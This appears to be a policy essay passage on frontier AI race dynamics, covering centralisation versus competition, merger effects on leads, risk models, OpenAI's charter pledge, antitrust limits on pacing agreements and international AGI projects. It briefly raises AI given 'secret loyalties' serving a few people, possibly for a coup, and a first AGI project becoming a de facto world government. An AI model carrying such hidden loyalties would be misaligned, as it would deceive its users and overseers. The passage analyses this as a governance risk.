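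Their main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitor with the expertise to expose its misconduct and no commercial need to sell its best models. It would also be closer to the government. These conditions would make it easier for a few people to give the AI *secret loyalties*, hidden biases towards their own interests, and perhaps to use it in a coup. The government could impose checks and require the project to sell access, but it could later drop those rules, whereas competing companies have to sell to survive.

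Davidson and Hadshar conclude that nobody should be confident either way. Their best guess is that centralising would be harmful on balance, because it would concentrate power. That guess partly depends on their estimate that the risk from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent. Someone who put the risk at 50 per cent would give more weight to racing and less to concentration of power. They also say that how well either arrangement is done matters more than which one is chosen. In a later comment, one of them wrote that other conversations had made them more worried about racing, and that two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

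### The case for one project

The best arguments for centralising came from commenters on the same note. One of them, Aaron Scher, argued that each additional project is another chance of building a dangerous AI. He also doubted that regulation could replace a merger, because he expected light regulation to fail and thought that regulation strict enough to work would itself be a form of central control. Whether strict regulation counts as central control is partly a matter of definition, but his prediction about light regulation has held up well. By late 2026, the United States had a voluntary accord on safety audits and no limit on speed, so the well-regulated group of companies that Davidson and Hadshar compare with a single project does not exist.

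Another argument for fewer developers is that the worst-protected company determines how safe the models are from theft. Suppose a spy has a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a single project. For several projects with equally good models to be as safe overall, the spy's chance against each would have to be 21 per cent with three projects, 13 per cent with five and 3 per cent with twenty. Davidson and Hadshar reply that protection only has to be good enough, and that the American government could probably provide a high standard for two to five projects. If they are right, security is a strong reason to avoid having twenty developers but only a weak reason to go from three to one.

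A third commenter thought that Davidson and Hadshar had missed the most important benefit of a single project, that it would be much slower. The commenter gave the example of fusion power. Many groups tried different reactors in the 1960s, but supporters of one design, the tokamak, then won most of the government funding for about half a century, and progress became very slow. Somebody else replied that fusion needed better magnets and electronics, so the field may have centralised because the problem was hard. Davidson and Hadshar had counted slowness as a disadvantage because it shortens the lead over China. It is a benefit only if the extra time goes into safety before the first outsider catches up. On public scores, American developers were three months ahead of the first outsider in late 2026.

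Forethought also describes a compromise that would take away much of a single project's power. The project would do only pretraining and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as the best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Companies could no longer compete by starting larger pretraining runs, but customers could still choose among suppliers.

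However, much of the recent progress in AI has come from later stages of training, as the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5.2 showed. If private companies did that training, they would start from the same point and compete from there, so the lead would be close to zero and the near-peer count would equal the number of companies with access. If the project did it, the companies would have little left to do except sell the product, and the project would decide who got which model, and when. Companies could adapt the models on the project's own computers, which would avoid spreading copies that a spy could steal.

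Forethought suggests the opposite approach if the field stays divided: limit the lead by keeping more developers close to the leader. The leader would have to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the *effective compute* of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra chips. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that each doubling of compute takes a little over three months, so no buyer would be more than about eleven months behind.

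### When a merger moves the lead and the number in opposite directions

The discussion of halts used a field of five developers with lags of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7 months. Suppose the first three are American with equal compute, and the last two are Chinese with equal compute. If the three American developers merge, the new project has three times the compute each of them had, which is about 1.6 doublings and worth roughly five months at the same rate.

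| What happens | Lead over the runner-up | Near-peers within 4 months | Near-peers within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | 1 month | 3 | 4 |
| The Americans merge but get no faster | 3 months | 1 | 2 |
| The Americans merge and pool their compute | 8 months | 0 | 1 |
| The Chinese developers merge too | 5 months | 0 | 1 |
| China also doubles its project's compute | 2 months | 1 | 1 |

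In the second row, the lead triples because the two closest rivals have joined the leader, not because any developer has sped up or slowed down. The first Chinese developer is still three months behind. The leader gains time only in the third row, and the Chinese response in the last two rows more than cancels that gain. China's project ends up two months behind instead of three, although the number of developers has fallen from five to two.

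The smaller field still has advantages. After the merger, one project could decide on a three-month American pause that previously needed three companies to agree. The two remaining projects could also negotiate directly, although concern about relative gains is strongest when there are only two rivals. These lags apply once the extra compute has had time to take effect. Before then, the reorganisation would probably slow the American project for some months, and the announcement alone could set off the Chinese response.

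### Consolidation and a cautious public laboratory

Economists who study the AGI race are more favourable to consolidation than Davidson and Hadshar are, partly because their models leave out coups and secret loyalties. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation and a cautious public project can each improve welfare in some circumstances. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda recommending policies that limit the number of competitors "and then offer support", so that the remaining firms have the resources for both safety and progress.

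*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* presents Gan's model, in which the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent with three developers. It falls to 53 per cent with two, to 54 per cent if all three use a quarter of their compute for safety instead of a twentieth, and to 47 per cent under the best common rule that delays AGI by no more than a year. Removing one of the three developers therefore reduces the risk about as much as a fivefold increase in the share of compute used for safety. The 53 per cent figure assumes that one developer closes and the other two keep only their own compute. A merger would give the combined developer more compute and so a faster pace.

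Adding a cautious public laboratory would lower risk, even though it increases the number of developers. In the simple model of a fixed pool used earlier, three private firms with 20 units each spend 5 on speed, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. Suppose a public laboratory with 30 units joins them and spends 5 on speed and 25 on safety, which is enough to make its AI safe. The chance of disaster falls to 28 per cent, mostly because the safe laboratory might win. The private firms also cut their spending on speed slightly, to about 4.6 units each, because losing to a safe rival is less bad than losing to a dangerous one. Adding a fourth private firm with 20 units instead would raise the chance of disaster to 42 per cent.

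The public laboratory in this example has 50% more than any private firm, and a laboratory that nobody expects to win would not change anyone's behaviour. UChicago News mentions Switzerland as a country advancing a similar model, but the Swiss project is too far behind to change how others behave. The example also assumes that a government would keep to its cautious plan if it were ahead.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

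A developer can also reduce the number by withdrawing. OpenAI promised in its Charter, published in April 2018, that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, and that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the pledge as an answer to the danger of a race late in AGI development that leaves no time for precautions.

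There is no public sign that OpenAI has invoked the promise. It was still competing in late 2026, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks of Anthropic's Fable 5.2. That does not show that it broke the promise, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough and shares its values. With three companies within two months of one another, it could reasonably say that no rival was far enough ahead. The promise is therefore harder to apply in a close field than when one developer has a long lead, even though a withdrawal from a close field would do more to reduce racing. OpenAI's outside investors would also have reason to object if it gave up a leading position to help a competitor.

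Even if OpenAI had kept its promise to stop competing and help the leader, three rivals in a field of five would still have been racing the leader. The help might have mattered more than the withdrawal, because the two companies' combined compute would have lengthened the lead.

### What competition law allows

American law makes both mergers and agreements among leading developers difficult. The Clayton Act bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Under guidelines adopted in 2023, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission presume harm if a merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, by more than 100 points, to above 1,800.

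| Equal developers | Index before | Index after two merge | Do the agencies presume harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,333 | 5,556 | Yes |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2,800 | Yes |
| 20 | 500 | 550 | No |

The agencies would therefore object least where a single merger makes the least difference. Much depends on how they define the market. Akimitsu's usage figures put the index near 1,150, and a merger of two average providers would raise it to about 1,400, without triggering the presumption. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the European Commission has revised its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years.

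Competition authorities seem unlikely to increase the number of developers by breaking companies up. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* describes a shift towards rules on conduct. In September 2026, for instance, a judge declined to make Google sell its advertising exchange, although the court had found Google held an illegal monopoly.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between competitors. A *pacing agreement*, in which laboratories promise to slow down together, could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The firm adds that existing exemptions give only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, requires courts to weigh the benefits of a qualifying research venture against its harms. Gan argues that the law could distinguish a limit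 on research from an agreement on prices, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. He was giving a personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*), but he has since become a vice-chair of the White House task force on AI. Legal 500 reports that private plaintiffs have filed a new lawsuit accusing leading developers of coordinating to slow technological progress.

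The DOJ sounded more open. Stanley Woodward, who heads its Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety, and offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, and the former FTC chair Lina Khan also saw no need for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which collects these views, reports that the DOJ is considering new guidance. Woodward's model is a 2014 statement that allowed companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq notes that this model may not cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases, the main elements of a halt.

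Companies also lack general guidance on working with competitors. The agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and in February 2026 asked for views on a replacement. *The "Safety" Cartel* reports one proposal to protect research partnerships below a 25 per cent market share. If that means the partners' combined share, no two developers would qualify in a field of three or five equals, but four would in a field of twenty. On 17 November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether an agreement to slow down needed special protection. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with one another.

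### One project for several countries

An international project would try to replace many decision-makers with one. Davidson and Hadshar think the case for merging American and Chinese projects is stronger than the case for merging only American ones, because the American government can regulate its own companies but not China's. They also think the two countries are very unlikely to agree to merge. A commenter doubted that governments would put more effort into a shared project than into secret national ones, which could use whatever their spies learned from the shared project.

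Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a more modest version, modelled on Intelsat, which set up the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would lead the project and make daily decisions, other member countries would have a real say in a few important ones, and non-members would share the benefits. Intelsat began in 1964 under interim rules that gave the American member 61 per cent of the votes. The Soviet Union stayed out, and in 1971 it and its allies founded a rival, Intersputnik. A similar AGI project could bring the American and allied governments together and still leave China as a competitor.

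The number of decision-makers inside the project depends on its voting rules. If continuing to train requires unanimity, any member can stop it, so adding members makes a stop more likely. If pausing requires unanimity, adding members makes a pause less likely. With weighted votes like Intelsat's, one country can decide alone, which is faster but gives the others little protection.

Forethought warns that after a large enough burst of AI progress, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. It therefore prefers a coalition of democracies under temporary rules that would assure outsiders of their sovereignty. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) instead describes an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses, because its contributors think traditional arms control is poorly suited to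 AGI.

Other proposals would centralise less. One note in Forethought's series proposes restricting only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI that does AI research, and encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. Companies would have less reason to resist, but the author is unsure whether developers can separate the two. Another note proposes that when AI crosses agreed thresholds, the United States pause for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. The United States could pause for a month in late 2026 without losing its lead, provided that every American developer near the front took part.

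*My rough ranking of different ways superintelligence could be developed*, a forum comment, ranks an international coalition first for safety, in the hope that it could gain a lead of ten years or more. Every developer in the late-2026 table was less than a year behind the leader. At a little over three months of lead for each doubling of compute, a ten-year lead would take about 37 doublings, which pooling compute could not provide. The coalition would therefore have to stop or greatly slow the developers outside it, so it would face the same problems as a halt or a decisive act.
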